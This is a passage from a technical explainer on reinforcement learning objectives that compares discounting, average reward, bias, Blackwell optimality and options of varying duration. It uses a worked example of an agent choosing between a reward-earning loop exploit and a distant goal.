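Hutter (2006) argues in *General Discounting versus Average Reward* that for every effective horizon there is a task that needs a longer one, so a designer can't fix short-sightedness by choosing one long horizon for all tasks. A horizon of 5 is enough for tic-tac-toe, for example, but not for chess.

In the restarting version of the worked example, an agent with a discount factor of 0.95 attempts the goal if each attempt takes at most 35 steps. If we move the goal one step further away and keep the prize the same, the agent loops instead, even though repeated attempts would earn 2.8 points per step and the loop earns 1. With a discount factor of 0.96, the agent would attempt the goal at this distance, but it would still choose the loop if the goal were far enough away, even if we raised the prize to keep the reward per step unchanged.

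The effective horizon can be measured in more than one way. Hutter counts the steps until only half of the total weight remains, which is about 14 for a discount factor of 0.95. He calls $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 20 here, the quasi-horizon. By either measure, a large enough reward beyond the horizon can still decide the agent's choice. In the table above, for example, an agent with a horizon of 10 steps attempts a goal that takes 20.

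A sharp cut-off causes a different problem. Suppose the agent always plans for the next 50 steps and ignores everything later. In the ending version, its best plan is to loop for 30 steps and then set out for the goal, which earns 130 points. After one step, it looks 50 steps ahead again and plans to loop for 30 more, so it never sets out. Hutter uses a similar example to show that an agent with a moving window can keep changing its mind, although chess programs often plan this way successfully. Discounting by a constant factor avoids this, since an agent that plans to set out later has no reason to change the plan when the time comes.

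The horizon also affects how much an agent should learn about its options. In a bandit problem, the agent repeatedly chooses among several slot machines without knowing how much each pays on average. Trying an unfamiliar machine may reduce the agent's reward now, and what it learns is useful only later. Hutter notes that for any discount factor below 1, even an agent that draws the best possible conclusions from its experience can get stuck with an inferior machine. An agent that doesn't know how often attempts at the goal succeed could stay with a familiar exploit for the same reason. This could happen even if its learning algorithm works correctly, because the discounted benefit of experimenting further may be smaller than the reward it would give up.

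One alternative Hutter discusses weights the reward on step $k$ by $1/(k(k+1))$. The weights fall more and more slowly, so the effective horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, and the agent's plans remain consistent. Hutter reports that such an agent eventually performs as well as one that knew the environment from the start, if the environment is a Markov decision process in which no mistake is permanent.

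In the ending version of the worked example, leaving the loop is permanent. An agent whose horizon grows with age should loop 12 times while it is still short-sighted, then set out on step 13. But if it first reached the starting point after step 53, it should loop forever, because its horizon would have passed the upper edge of the window, making it too patient to leave.

Learning gets harder as the horizon gets longer, so designers can't choose $\gamma$ only by asking which policy should win. Dewanto and Gallagher review results in which the error or the amount of experience needed grows with $1/(1-\gamma)$. They also cite a finding that a lower discount factor is likely to help when rewards are rare, because the improvement in the agent's value estimates outweighs the loss from the shorter horizon. The attempt in the worked example has a rare reward of this kind. A designer might therefore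 lower $\gamma$ to speed up learning and unintentionally pass the point at which the goal stops being optimal. That point is difficult to find because it varies between tasks of the same family and can be hard to calculate even when all the rewards and probabilities are known.

### A lower discount factor as a deterrent

Théberge, Descoteaux and colleagues (2023) suggested in *What Matters in Reinforcement Learning for Tractography* that a short horizon might prevent an exploit. They trained agents to trace nerve fibres through the brain's white matter, using scans that show the direction in which water diffuses. At each step, an agent earned reward for following the local direction of the fibres and for moving smoothly. Tracing stopped when the agent left the white matter, for example by reaching grey matter, where a fibre properly ends.

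Longer paths gave the agent more steps on which to earn reward, even if they were anatomically implausible. According to Théberge and colleagues, agents might therefore turn round inside the white matter and go back to avoid reaching the end. An agent lost reward while turning because it was out of line with the fibres, but it could recover the loss by tracing them in the opposite direction.

The search for the best training settings selected discount factors between 0.5 and 0.85 for most agents, below the 0.9 to 0.99 that Théberge and colleagues describe as standard. They suggested that a lower value might deter looping, because a short-sighted agent would give the later gain little weight against the immediate loss. They didn't test this. The search picked the settings that produced the most valid connections rather than the fewest loops. The group's earlier work had pointed towards higher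 discount factors, but it had tried nothing below 0.85.

The suggestion is plausible for this exploit because the loss comes first. In the worked example, the loop gives reward immediately and the goal gives it late, so the loop would have the higher discounted return at discount factors from 0.5 to 0.85. Lowering $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.95 would make the agent attempt the goal, but lowering it further to 0.85 would make it choose the loop again.

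## Average reward and its link to discounting

Average reward, or gain, is the long-run reward per step, and it needs no discount factor. In the ending version of the worked example, an agent that attempts the goal earns an expected 100 points and then nothing. Its expected average after $T$ steps is $100/T$, which falls towards 0, while the exploit's loop earns 1 point per step forever. The exploit therefore beats the goal under average reward, even if the prize is raised to a million points.

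In the restarting version, the agent can earn the 100 points every 20 steps. Its gain is then 5 per step, so repeatedly reaching the goal earns more than the loop.

Many tasks fall between the two because they take time to set up again. Suppose the agent has to wait $d$ steps without reward after each attempt before it can start another. Its gain is $100/(20+d)$, which is above the loop's gain of 1 only when $d$ is below 80. The ending version corresponds to an infinite $d$. The limit is 80 because the loop would have earned 20 points during the attempt, so an agent that has just finished one is 80 points ahead on average, and it loses 1 point of that lead with each step of waiting.

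In CoastRunners, the time between crossing the finish line and starting the next race would considerably affect the boat's average reward. If the game stopped for good after the finish, a one-off bonus for finishing would add nothing to the long-run average.

### Rewards that the average ignores

As a run grows without bound, any finite reward or loss stops affecting the average. An agent that wastes its first million steps and then loops has a gain of 1, the same as an agent that loops from the start. Similarly, the best plan under a time limit of $H$ steps earned $H+80$ points, or $1+80/H$ per step. This approaches 1 as $H$ grows, so the average hardly distinguishes an agent that attempts the goal at the last moment from one that never does.

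Bias measures what the gain leaves out. It is the reward that a policy collects above or below its own long-run average:

$$b(\pi)=\lim_{T\to\infty}\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(R_t-g(\pi)\bigr)\right]$$

If this sum goes up and down forever, as it does when the agent keeps attempting the goal, the bias is the sum's own long-run average. The worked example gives these values at the starting point:

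| Policy | Gain | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Always loop | 1 | 0 |
| Attempt the goal, ending version | 0 | 100 |
| Always attempt, restarting at once | 5 | −47.5 |
| Always attempt, with an 80-step wait | 1 | 30.5 |

The bias is −47.5 because the prize comes at the end of each attempt. Compared with a steady 5 points per step, the agent falls up to 95 points behind before each prize and then catches up, so it is 47.5 points behind on average.

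With an 80-step wait, the loop and the goal have equal gain, and bias can break the tie. The goal has the higher bias because the prize arrives on step 20 of a 100-step cycle, which puts the agent ahead of a steady 1 point per step for most of the cycle. If the wait came before the attempt, the goal's bias would be −49.5 and the loop would rank higher. In the ending version, the goal's bias is 100 points higher than the loop's, but this doesn't change the ranking, because bias matters only between policies with the same gain.

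When each step gives a negative reward, finishing has a higher gain than continuing forever. In the line of six positions from Georgiev and colleagues, an agent with a discount factor below about 0.916 stayed at position 0 and received −1 per step forever. Staying has a gain of −1, while every policy that reaches the goal has a gain of 0, so an agent that maximises gain goes to the goal. But maximising gain doesn't require it to go at once, since an agent that waits ten steps before walking also has a gain of 0. Waiting has a bias of −25, compared with −15 for walking at once, so only the second criterion, bias, rules out the delay.

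### Learning to maximise gain and bias

R-learning, which Schwartz introduced in 1993, is the basic algorithm for learning from experience under average reward. According to *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (2026), it has the same structure as Q-learning, the standard discounted method, which keeps a running estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the value of each action $a$ in each state $s$. R-learning also keeps an estimate $\hat g$ of the gain and subtracts it from every reward:

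$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[R-\hat g+\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\alpha$ sets how far each new experience moves the estimate. If actions differ in length, the algorithm must subtract more for the longer ones. Suppose an agent in the restarting version has only looped so far, so its estimate of the gain is 1. A pass through the loop then counts as 0, and an attempt at the goal counts as $100-20=80$. Once the agent has made enough attempts to learn this, it should switch. Its estimate of the gain then rises to 5, and each pass through the loop counts as a loss of 4.

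Sridhar Mahadevan, who devised the original version of the printer and mailroom example, surveyed such algorithms in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning* (1996). Several provably find a policy with the highest gain, but none could reliably find one that also has the highest bias among those policies. This matters most in tasks with an absorbing goal, where many policies tie at a gain of 0 and differ only in the reward they collect on the way. On the line of six positions, such an algorithm could produce an agent that takes longer than necessary to reach the goal.

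Mahadevan also tested R-learning in a grid world with random moves and on a simulated robot. With careful tuning, it did better than Q-learning in both, but it was sensitive to how the agent explored and could settle into a suboptimal cycle. An observer might mistake such a cycle for an exploit that beats the goal, when the goal has the higher gain and the agent has not learned to reach it.

Both problems have since seen progress. In 2020, Schneckenreither proposed a method that adjusts discounted values for the average reward, aiming to find policies that also do well in the finer comparisons. For problems whose rewards and probabilities are known, O'Sullivan and Veinott published an exact method in 2017 that finds bias-optimal policies and settles any remaining ties. It solves three linear programs per state plus three more, or 63 for a problem with 20 states. Grand-Clément and Petrik knew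 of no available implementation of it when they wrote *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023). They also mention a 2022 algorithm by Boone and Gaujal that learns from samples, but it works only in a special case where maximising bias is enough.

### Splitting a discounted value into gain and bias

Gain and bias also explain much of what happened under discounting. Blackwell showed in 1962 that the discounted value of a policy splits into three parts:

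$$V_\gamma(\pi)=\frac{g(\pi)}{1-\gamma}+b(\pi)+e(\pi,\gamma)$$

The last part, $e$, vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches 1. At a discount factor of 0.99, the parts are as follows:

| Policy | Gain part | Bias | Remainder | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always loop | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Attempt the goal, ending version | 0 | 100 | −17.4 | 82.6 |
| Always attempt, restarting version | 500 | −47.5 | 1.2 | 453.7 |

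Only the gain part grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. In the ending version, the loop's gain part therefore eventually overtakes the goal's bias of 100, which is why the discount window has an upper edge. This would happen at an effective horizon of 100 steps if we ignored the remainder, but including it lowers the horizon to the 78 steps found earlier.

The same calculation gives a rough rule for any two policies where one has the higher gain and the other the higher bias. The better choice changes at an effective horizon of about the difference in bias divided by the difference in gain. In the printer and mailroom example, the printer has a gain of 1 and a bias of −2, and the mailroom has a gain of 2 and a bias of −9, so the estimate is 7 steps. The exact figure is about 5. The rule is more accurate when the horizon is long compared with the task, because the remainder is then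 small.

In the restarting version, the goal has the higher gain, so it must win when $\gamma$ is close enough to 1. This is why the discount window there has only a lower edge, at about 0.871. The goal is worth more than the loop when

$$\frac{100\,\gamma^{19}}{1-\gamma^{20}}>\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\quad\text{or, equivalently,}\quad 100>1+\frac{1}{\gamma}+\frac{1}{\gamma^2}+\dots+\frac{1}{\gamma^{19}}$$

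The sum on the right falls steadily as $\gamma$ rises, and it reaches 20 at $\gamma=1$, so it passes 100 only once.

A small change to the restart brings back the upper edge, at a long horizon. With a wait of 81 steps, the goal's gain is $100/101$, just below the loop's, but the goal has a bias of about 30.7 and the loop has none. Dividing this bias by the difference in gain, about 0.0099, gives a horizon of 3,100 steps, which is also very close to the exact answer. An agent with a discount factor of 0.999, which most researchers would consider very high, has a horizon of only 1,000 steps, so it should attempt the goal even though the loop has the higher average reward.

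### Blackwell optimality and Veinott's criteria

A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor sufficiently close to 1. Always looping is Blackwell optimal in the ending version, and always attempting the goal is Blackwell optimal in the restarting version. A Blackwell-optimal policy always has the highest possible gain, but a policy with the highest possible gain may not be Blackwell optimal. For example, with an 80-step wait, both policies have a gain of 1, but only attempting the goal is Blackwell optimal.

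Every decision process with finitely many states and actions has such a policy, as Grand-Clément and Petrik explain. The discounted value of a fixed policy is a ratio of two polynomials in $\gamma$, so the values of two policies are equal either at every discount factor or at only finitely many. Since only finitely many policies assign a fixed action to each state, their ranking can change at only finitely many discount factors. It therefore stops changing once $\gamma$ is close enough to 1.

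In 1969, Arthur Veinott introduced a family of criteria that lead from gain to Blackwell optimality in stages. As Dewanto and Gallagher present it, a policy $\pi^*$ is $n$-discount optimal if, for every other policy $\pi$ and every starting state,

$$\lim_{\gamma\to1}\frac{V_\gamma(\pi^*)-V_\gamma(\pi)}{(1-\gamma)^n}\ge 0$$

With $n=-1$, the division keeps only the difference in gain. With $n=0$, gain is still compared first, and bias breaks ties. Higher values of $n$ add further terms from the remainder, each of which counts only if all the earlier ones are equal.

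Those further terms can matter when a designer wants a quick result. Suppose the ending version had no loop but offered a shortcut that took 10 steps instead of 20, with the same prize and the same chance of success. Both routes have a gain of 0 and a bias of 100, so neither measure favors the shortcut. For $\gamma$ near 1, their discounted values are about $100-1{,}900(1-\gamma)$ for the long route and $100-900(1-\gamma)$ for the short one. The criterion with $n=1$ compares these last terms and selects the shortcut.

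In a problem with $N$ states, the family effectively ends at $n=N-2$, because a policy that is optimal for that $n$ is also Blackwell optimal. In *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games*, Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025) recall this result from Veinott's work and prove that a much smaller $n$ can be enough when actions have no random effects and the rewards are not too large. The required $n$ then grows roughly with $\sqrt{N}$.

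### How close to 1 the discount factor must be

Blackwell optimality suggests that ordinary discounted methods can maximise gain if the discount factor is close enough to 1, but it is hard to know how close it must be. Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the value above which every discount-optimal policy is also Blackwell optimal. It is about 0.871 in the restarting version and 0.987 in the ending version.

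They distinguish this from the discount factor above which one particular Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal, and say that earlier work overlooked the difference. In one of their examples, the only Blackwell-optimal policy is optimal at every discount factor from 0.5 upwards, but the Blackwell discount factor is 0.75, because another policy ties with it there. A designer who solved the problem at exactly 0.75 could end up with the policy that isn't Blackwell-optimal.

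Hutter's point that no fixed horizon is long enough for every task holds even for very small problems. In another example from Grand-Clément and Petrik, the agent can stay where it is and earn nothing, or lose 1 point by moving to a state that gives $\varepsilon$ points per step forever. Moving is worthwhile only when $\gamma$ is above $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, the agent needs an effective horizon of about 1,000 steps for moving to be worthwhile, and a smaller $\varepsilon$ requires a longer horizon.

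A general bound therefore has to depend on the problem's rewards and probabilities. Grand-Clément and Petrik derived one for any finite decision process from the number of states and the size of the numbers needed to write them down. They treated the Blackwell discount factor as a root of a polynomial that also has a root at 1, and used an algebraic theorem that limits how close two roots can be.

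Gaubert and colleagues tightened the bounds and extended them to two-player games, which include a single agent's problem as a special case. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, tightened them again by comparing only policies that differ in a single state. They also corrected one of the 2025 methods, which relied on a published theorem that omitted a necessary condition.

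The restarting version has 20 states, and we can treat its prize as a certain 100 points, since only the expected reward matters. For any problem without random moves that has 20 states and whole-number rewards of at most 100, the two papers guarantee that the following effective horizons are long enough:

| What the discounted solution must achieve | Gaubert and colleagues | Allamigeon and colleagues |
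|---|---|---|
| Highest gain | 24 million steps | 532,000 steps |
| Blackwell optimality | 331 trillion steps | 141 million steps |

The restarting version needs a horizon of only about 8 steps. The bounds are much larger because they have to cover the worst problem of that size, and some problems need very long horizons. Allamigeon and colleagues construct one in which the agent can either wait and earn nothing or give up points to try to reach a state that gives 1 point per step forever. In a 20-state version where the agent loses 1 point per try, it must win 19 coin tosses in a row, and any loss sends it back to the start. Trying repeatedly has a gain of 1, since the agent will eventually succeed. But a discounting agent should try only if its effective horizon is longer than about 524,000 steps, and each extra state doubles that figure.

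Reversing the signs turns the same construction into a dangerous exploit. Each use earns 1 point but has a 1 in 524,288 chance of trapping the agent in a state where it loses 1 point per step forever. An agent that maximizes average reward should never use the exploit, while an agent with a horizon of 100,000 steps should use it at every opportunity.

Problems without randomness can also require horizons that grow faster than any fixed power of the number of states, although the known examples are less extreme. Long horizons are a modest obstacle when the problem is fully known. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that linear programming can find a Blackwell-optimal policy in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem's description, even with a discount factor extremely close to 1. Long horizons are a much bigger obstacle for an agent that learns by trial and error. Gaubert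 and colleagues cite methods based on Q-learning in which the amount of experience required grows with the cube of the effective horizon, so a horizon ten times as long takes about a thousand times as much experience.

### Whether discounting suits tasks that never end

*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, by Abhishek Naik and four colleagues, makes a more basic objection. The objection applies to continuing tasks with function approximation, in which the agent chooses actions with a formula, such as a neural network, that has too few adjustable numbers to represent every policy.

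In a small problem, the agent can store a separate choice for every state, and some policy then has the highest discounted value from every state, so nobody has to decide which states matter most. With function approximation, the agent usually can't represent that policy. Among the policies it can represent, one may be better from some states and another from others, and the usual definition of optimality doesn't rank them.

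Suppose the restarting version had two starting points, 20 and 40 steps from the goal, and every loop or attempt took the agent from one to the other. If the agent can't tell them apart, it must either always loop or always attempt the goal. With a discount factor of 0.9, looping is worth 10 points from either start. Attempting the goal is worth 13.7 from the near start and 1.8 from the far one, so neither policy is better from both starting points.

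One way to decide is to count only the value from the agent's starting state. The agent should then always attempt the goal if it starts at the near point and always loop if it starts at the far one, even though it will visit both points equally often in either case. Naik and colleagues object that this gives too much weight to the early part of an endless task, since the agent may never return to its first state.

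They consider it more natural to weight each state by the share of time $d_\pi(s)$ that the agent spends there. But the discount factor then drops out:

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,V_\gamma(\pi,s)=g(\pi)$$

This is because an agent observed at a random moment has the same expected reward on every later step, which is its gain. Discounting only multiplies this gain by $1/(1-\gamma)$. In the example with two starting points, attempting the goal earns 200 points every 60 steps, or 3.3 per step, and beats the loop at every discount factor. Naik and colleagues conclude that researchers should maximise average reward directly.

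Changing $\gamma$ can still change the policy in existing algorithms such as Q-learning, which chooses the action with the highest discounted value in each state instead of maximising the weighted average. Naik and colleagues also reject raising $\gamma$ towards 1 as a remedy, because the required value depends on facts about the task that the agent doesn't know and most discounted algorithms become less stable as $\gamma$ rises.

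The title of Naik and colleagues' paper claims more than its argument supports. Discounted value from a given distribution of starting states is a single number, and maximising it is an optimisation problem. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) writes the discounted objective this way, as an expected value over whole trajectories. Naik and colleagues acknowledge this option but reject it as unsuitable for continuing tasks, so the disagreement is about which time steps should count. If the agent has a fixed chance of being stopped after each step, its early steps are most of those it will take, and weighting the starting state is right. Dewanto and Gallagher accept discounting in such cases and argue for average reward where the environment gives no reason to discount.

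Pitis (2019) defended discounting on decision-theoretic grounds in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, a few months before Naik and colleagues' paper. He considers a wider range of preferences than a fixed discount factor allows, and shows that there is still a unique decision process with a fixed $\gamma$ below 1 whose optimal values match the true utility of the optimal policy. For other policies, value and utility can differ. This justifies a fixed discount factor when the agent can reach the optimal policy, but Naik and colleagues are concerned with agents that can't, and that have to choose among policies whose values may not match their utilities.

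The computational case for average reward is also open to doubt. In *On Average Versus Discounted Reward Temporal-Difference Learning*, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (2002) compared the average-reward and discounted versions of temporal-difference learning, which estimates values from the differences between successive predictions. When the estimates are weighted sums of fixed features, the discounted method approaches the average-reward method as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The two also behave similarly during learning if the constant feature is scaled correctly. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy suggest that poor scaling may explain the advantages earlier experiments found for average reward. Their result weakens the claim that high discount factors are unworkable, but it doesn't bear on which objective is right.

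*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) studies pricing programs that learn from experience. It cites Naik and colleagues' argument as the reason for maximising average reward, since the state in that setting varies continuously and no table could hold every policy.

Average reward also has a weakness in tasks that can end. It ranks all policies by a single number only if the gain doesn't depend on where the agent starts, and *Implicit Updates for Average-Reward Temporal Difference Learning* (2025) notes that researchers commonly assume conditions that guarantee this. The ending version violates those conditions, because a looping agent has a gain of 1 from the starting point and 0 once the task is over. Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that even checking one of the usual conditions can be computationally intractable for a large problem.

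Gain can also jump when the policy barely changes, which makes gain hard to improve through small adjustments to the policy. In the ending version, an agent that always loops has a gain of 1. If it instead has a one-in-a-million chance of heading for the goal each time it visits the starting point, it will eventually leave the loop, and its gain is 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same change lowers its value by only about 0.002 points.

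## Actions that take different amounts of time

In the worked example, looping and setting out for the goal are each one decision, but the loop takes 1 step and the attempt at the goal takes 20. An agent that compares actions of different lengths has to track time as well as reward. Otherwise, it may overlook an exploit that earns little but finishes quickly, or prefer one that earns a lot but takes far too long.

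Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, call a course of action that can run for several steps an option. An option has a policy, which the agent follows until the option stops, and a probability of stopping in each state. An ordinary action is an option that always stops after one step. The office robot's trips to the printer and the mailroom were options, and so is the attempt at the goal.

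An agent that picks an option, follows it to the end and then picks another faces a semi-Markov decision process. For each state and option, this model gives the probabilities of the total reward, the duration and the state in which the option ends. It is called "semi" Markov because the current state is enough to predict what comes next only when the agent is choosing an option. Partway through an option, the prediction also depends on which option the agent is following. Ronald Howard was one of the first to study these models, and Bradtke and Duff adapted reinforcement learning to continuous-time decision problems in 1994.

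### Reward per cycle and time per cycle

Suppose the restarting version also contains a shortcut, an exploit that takes 2 steps, gives 12 points on the second and returns the agent to the starting point. An attempt at the goal takes 20 steps and earns 100 points on average, or 5 points per step. The shortcut earns far less per use but 6 points per step, so an agent that repeats it ten times in the same 20 steps earns 120 points.

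If we call the time from one visit to the starting point until the next a cycle, the long-run reward rate is

$$g(\pi)=\frac{\text{expected reward per cycle}}{\text{expected time per cycle}}$$

Over a large number $n$ of cycles, the agent collects about $n$ times the expected reward and uses about $n$ times the expected time, so $n$ cancels from the reward rate.

Wan, Naik and Sutton (2021) state two conditions in *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* under which dividing expected reward by expected time gives the long-run reward per step. The first is that every option has a finite expected duration. An option can be certain to end and still fail this condition. If it takes 2 steps with probability 1/2, 4 steps with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on, its expected duration is infinite, and repeating it for any finite reward each time gives a long-run rate of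 zero.

The second condition is that an agent following a fixed policy always ends up among the same recurring states, wherever it begins. The restarting version meets this condition because everything leads back to the starting point. The ending version fails it, and a looping agent's gain there depends on where it starts.

The ratio also gives the rate of an agent that mixes its options. An agent that alternates between the shortcut and the goal earns 112 points every 22 steps, or about 5.1 per step. This is below 5.5, the midpoint of the two rates, because the agent spends 20 of the 22 steps on the goal. A mixture's rate is the time-weighted average of the separate rates, so no mixture can beat the best single option here.

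A small delay can greatly lower the reward rate of a short option. Suppose the agent has to pause for one step after every option. The shortcut then earns 12 points in 3 steps, or 4 per step, while the goal earns 100 in 21 steps, or about 4.8 per step. The pause makes the goal the better choice because it lengthens the shortcut by half but the attempt at the goal by only a twentieth. An agent that left the pause out of its calculation would still choose the shortcut.

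### Charging each option for its time

In most tasks, options lead to different states, some with better prospects than others, so the agent can't simply divide each option's reward by its duration. The optimality equation for average reward deals with this by subtracting the reward rate for every step that an option takes:

$$Q(s,o)=\mathbb{E}\left[R-g\,L+\max_{o'}Q(s',o')\right]$$

Here $R$ is the total reward from option $o$, $L$ is its duration, and $s'$ is the state in which it ends. The $g$ that solves the equation is the highest reward rate the agent can achieve. In the worked example, every option leads back to the starting point, so the same future follows each one and their values differ only in the surplus $R-gL$.

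We can use the surplus to search for the best rate. An option with a positive surplus at the current rate earns more per step than the agent does now, so the agent should switch to it, recalculate the rate and check again. The search ends when no option has a positive surplus.

| Option | Points | Steps | Surplus at rate 1 | Surplus at rate 5 | Surplus at rate 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 1 | 1 | 0 | −4 | −5 |
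| Attempt the goal | 100 on average | 20 | 80 | 0 | −20 |
| Shortcut | 12 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 0 |

An agent that always attempts the goal earns 5 points per step. At that rate, it would earn 10 points in the 2 steps the shortcut takes. The shortcut earns 12, so the agent switches and its rate rises to 6. At the new rate, it would earn 120 points in the 20 steps an attempt at the goal takes, but the attempt earns only 100. The loop also earns 5 points less than the agent would earn at this rate in the same time, so the search stops at the shortcut.

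If an agent starts with the loop and picks the option with the largest surplus, it switches to the goal first, as in the R-learning example, and to the shortcut only on the next round. The goal's surplus is larger only because the attempt lasts longer. The surplus per step is 4 points for the goal and 5 for the shortcut.

The term $gL$ is the opportunity cost of time, which is the reward the agent would have earned on average if it had spent those steps in its usual way. An option can therefore become unattractive even if its own reward and duration don't change. After the agent discovers the shortcut, the attempt at the goal still earns 100 points in 20 steps, but $gL$ is larger because the shortcut has raised the agent's average reward per step.

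Sutlief, Walters and colleagues (2025), in *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making*, derive the same cost of time for animals and people deciding whether to take an opportunity. They define the opportunity's value as the immediate reward that would produce the same overall reward rate as taking it. They also separate two parts of the cost of time that are easy to confuse.

Suppose there is no shortcut and the agent can attempt the goal only after every ten passes through the loop. If it always declines, it earns 1 point per step. If it always accepts, it earns 110 points every 30 steps, or about 3.7 per step. By Sutlief and colleagues' definition, the attempt is worth about 27 points, because an immediate reward of that size after every ten passes would also produce a rate of about 3.7.

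The total cost of time is therefore about 73 points. The loop would have earned 20 of these points during the attempt, and Sutlief and colleagues call this part the opportunity cost, in a narrower sense of the term. They call the other 53 the apportionment cost. It arises because accepting raises the overall rate, which makes every step more valuable, including the steps of the attempt. If the agent only has to choose between accepting and declining, it can use either the lower or the higher rate, because the surplus is positive at both.

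Biologists have applied the same reasoning to how fast animals act. *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us* explains that an animal that takes longer over an action gives up the reward it would have earned in the extra time at its average rate, while acting faster takes more effort. An animal should therefore act faster when its surroundings offer more reward.

### Giving up partway

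So far the agent has had to finish every option it starts. Suppose instead that it can abandon an attempt at the goal and return immediately to the starting point. For each step it continues, it forgoes 6 points from the shortcut. Finishing is therefore worthwhile if 16 or fewer steps remain, because the agent would be forgoing at most 96 points for an expected reward that is still 100. An agent already four steps into an attempt should finish it, even though it should not have started.

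Wan and colleagues prove that if an agent interrupts an option whenever choosing again has a higher value, its reward rate never falls, and it rises if such interruptions can occur. This can make the goal beat an exploit. Suppose the agent can tell after 10 steps whether an attempt will fail. If it gives up on the failures, half of its attempts take 10 steps and half take 20. The rewards and the chance of success are unchanged, so it still earns 100 points per attempt on average, but attempts now average 15 steps. Its rate is therefore about 6.7, and the goal beats the shortcut.

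### Two accounting errors

Counting reward per decision instead of per unit of time gives the wrong rate. In the worked example, this makes the goal look better than the shortcut, by 100 points to 12. The same mistake can also favour an exploit. If someone packages 150 passes through the loop as a single option, that option earns 150 points per decision, more than the goal, although the agent behaves as before and still earns 1 point per step. Grouping actions into options changes the reward per decision but not the reward per step.

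The other error is to calculate a rate for each trial and then average those rates. Suppose an option always earns 50 points but takes either 10 or 90 steps, with equal chance. Its expected duration is 50 steps, so its true rate is

$$\frac{50}{\tfrac12(10+90)}=1$$

The trial rates are 5 points per step for a short trial and about 0.56 for a long one, so their average is

$$\frac12\left(\frac{50}{10}+\frac{50}{90}\right)\approx2.8$$

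An agent that used the second figure would choose this option over a steady source of 2 points per step and halve its reward. The average of trial rates weights short and long trials equally, but the agent spends nine tenths of its time in long ones.

The two calculations agree when every trial takes the same time. An attempt at the goal earns 10 points per step if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, so the average is 5, which is also the true rate. The error arises only when durations vary, and it always makes an option with a fixed reward look better than it is. An exploit that usually takes a long time but occasionally gives its reward almost immediately could therefore look much better than a dependable route to the goal.

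### Discounting by elapsed time

Discounting can handle options of different lengths as long as the discount depends on the time that passes and not on the number of decisions. If an option lasts $L$ steps, the agent discounts each reward within it by that reward's own delay and discounts everything afterwards by $\gamma^L$:

$$Q_\gamma(s,o)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{L}\gamma^{k-1}R_k+\gamma^{L}\max_{o'}Q_\gamma(s',o')\right]$$

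In continuous time, the weight $\gamma^{L}$ becomes $e^{-\beta L}$, where $\beta$ is the discount rate per unit of time. Wan and colleagues explain that a discounted model of an option doesn't need a separate estimate of the option's duration, because these weights already account for it. An average-reward model has to predict the expected duration as well as the undiscounted reward and the state in which the option ends.

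At a discount factor of 0.95, repeating the shortcut forever is worth about 117 points and repeatedly attempting the goal about 59. If a programmer applied the discount factor once per option rather than once per step, the shortcut would be worth 240 points and the goal 2,000. This mistake reverses the ranking because it treats a 20-step attempt at the goal as taking no longer than the 2-step shortcut.

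With correct discounting, the shortcut beats the goal at every discount factor because it has a higher reward rate and gives its first reward sooner. The shortcut loses to the loop only when the discount factor is below 1/11, so low that rewards after the first step count for little.

Random durations have a different effect under discounting. Suppose the option that takes 10 or 90 steps gives its 50 points on the last step. At a discount factor of 0.95, one use is worth about 16 points now. An option that always took 50 steps would have the same expected delay but be worth only 4 points. The chance of finishing early raises the value more than the chance of finishing late lowers it, because a reward 90 steps away is worth almost nothing and one 50 steps away is worth only slightly more. The higher value is justified if the agent has a real reason to discount, such as a constant risk of being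 stopped.

### Learning rates and durations from experience

An agent that doesn't know the durations has to estimate them while it is estimating the reward rate. Wan and colleagues began with a simple method that, like R-learning, subtracts the estimated reward rate, but does so once for every step the option was observed to take. They found it prone to instability, because the duration multiplies any error in the estimated rate. If the estimate is 1 point per step too high and an option takes 90 steps, the method subtracts 90 points too many.

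They solved this by dividing each adjustment by the option's expected duration, which the agent also learns. Dividing by the observed duration instead can give the wrong rate. An agent that repeats the 50-point option would then average the rates of single trials and settle on a rate of 2.8, whereas dividing by the expected duration leads it to the correct rate of 1.

Wan and colleagues proved that their method eventually finds the best rate if the agent keeps trying every option in every recurring state. They tested it on a grid of four rooms, where an agent repeatedly walked from a start to a goal for 1 point per arrival. The shortest route took 16 steps, so the highest possible rate was 0.0625 points per step. Agents with options for walking to the hallways learned faster than agents that could choose only single steps, but agents with only hallway options did badly in the long run because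 the goal was not in a hallway. Abhijit Gosavi's earlier method, from 2004, divides average reward by average duration and was more sensitive to its settings in the same test.

They also developed methods that learn from every step inside an option and don't need to estimate how long options last. In one experiment, an agent learned the values of the hallway options while taking only random single steps, without ever carrying out an option. In another, agents that could interrupt their options earned reward at a higher rate than agents that had to finish them.

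These proofs show that the estimates eventually become correct, but not how quickly. *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Average-reward Q-learning with Options* (Saha, Deb and colleagues, October 2026) gave the first guarantees of speed for learning with options under average reward. It covers two new methods, one that updates after each completed option and one that updates after each step. In both, the expected squared error after $k$ rounds of updates falls roughly in proportion to $1/k$, so halving the error itself takes about four times as many rounds.

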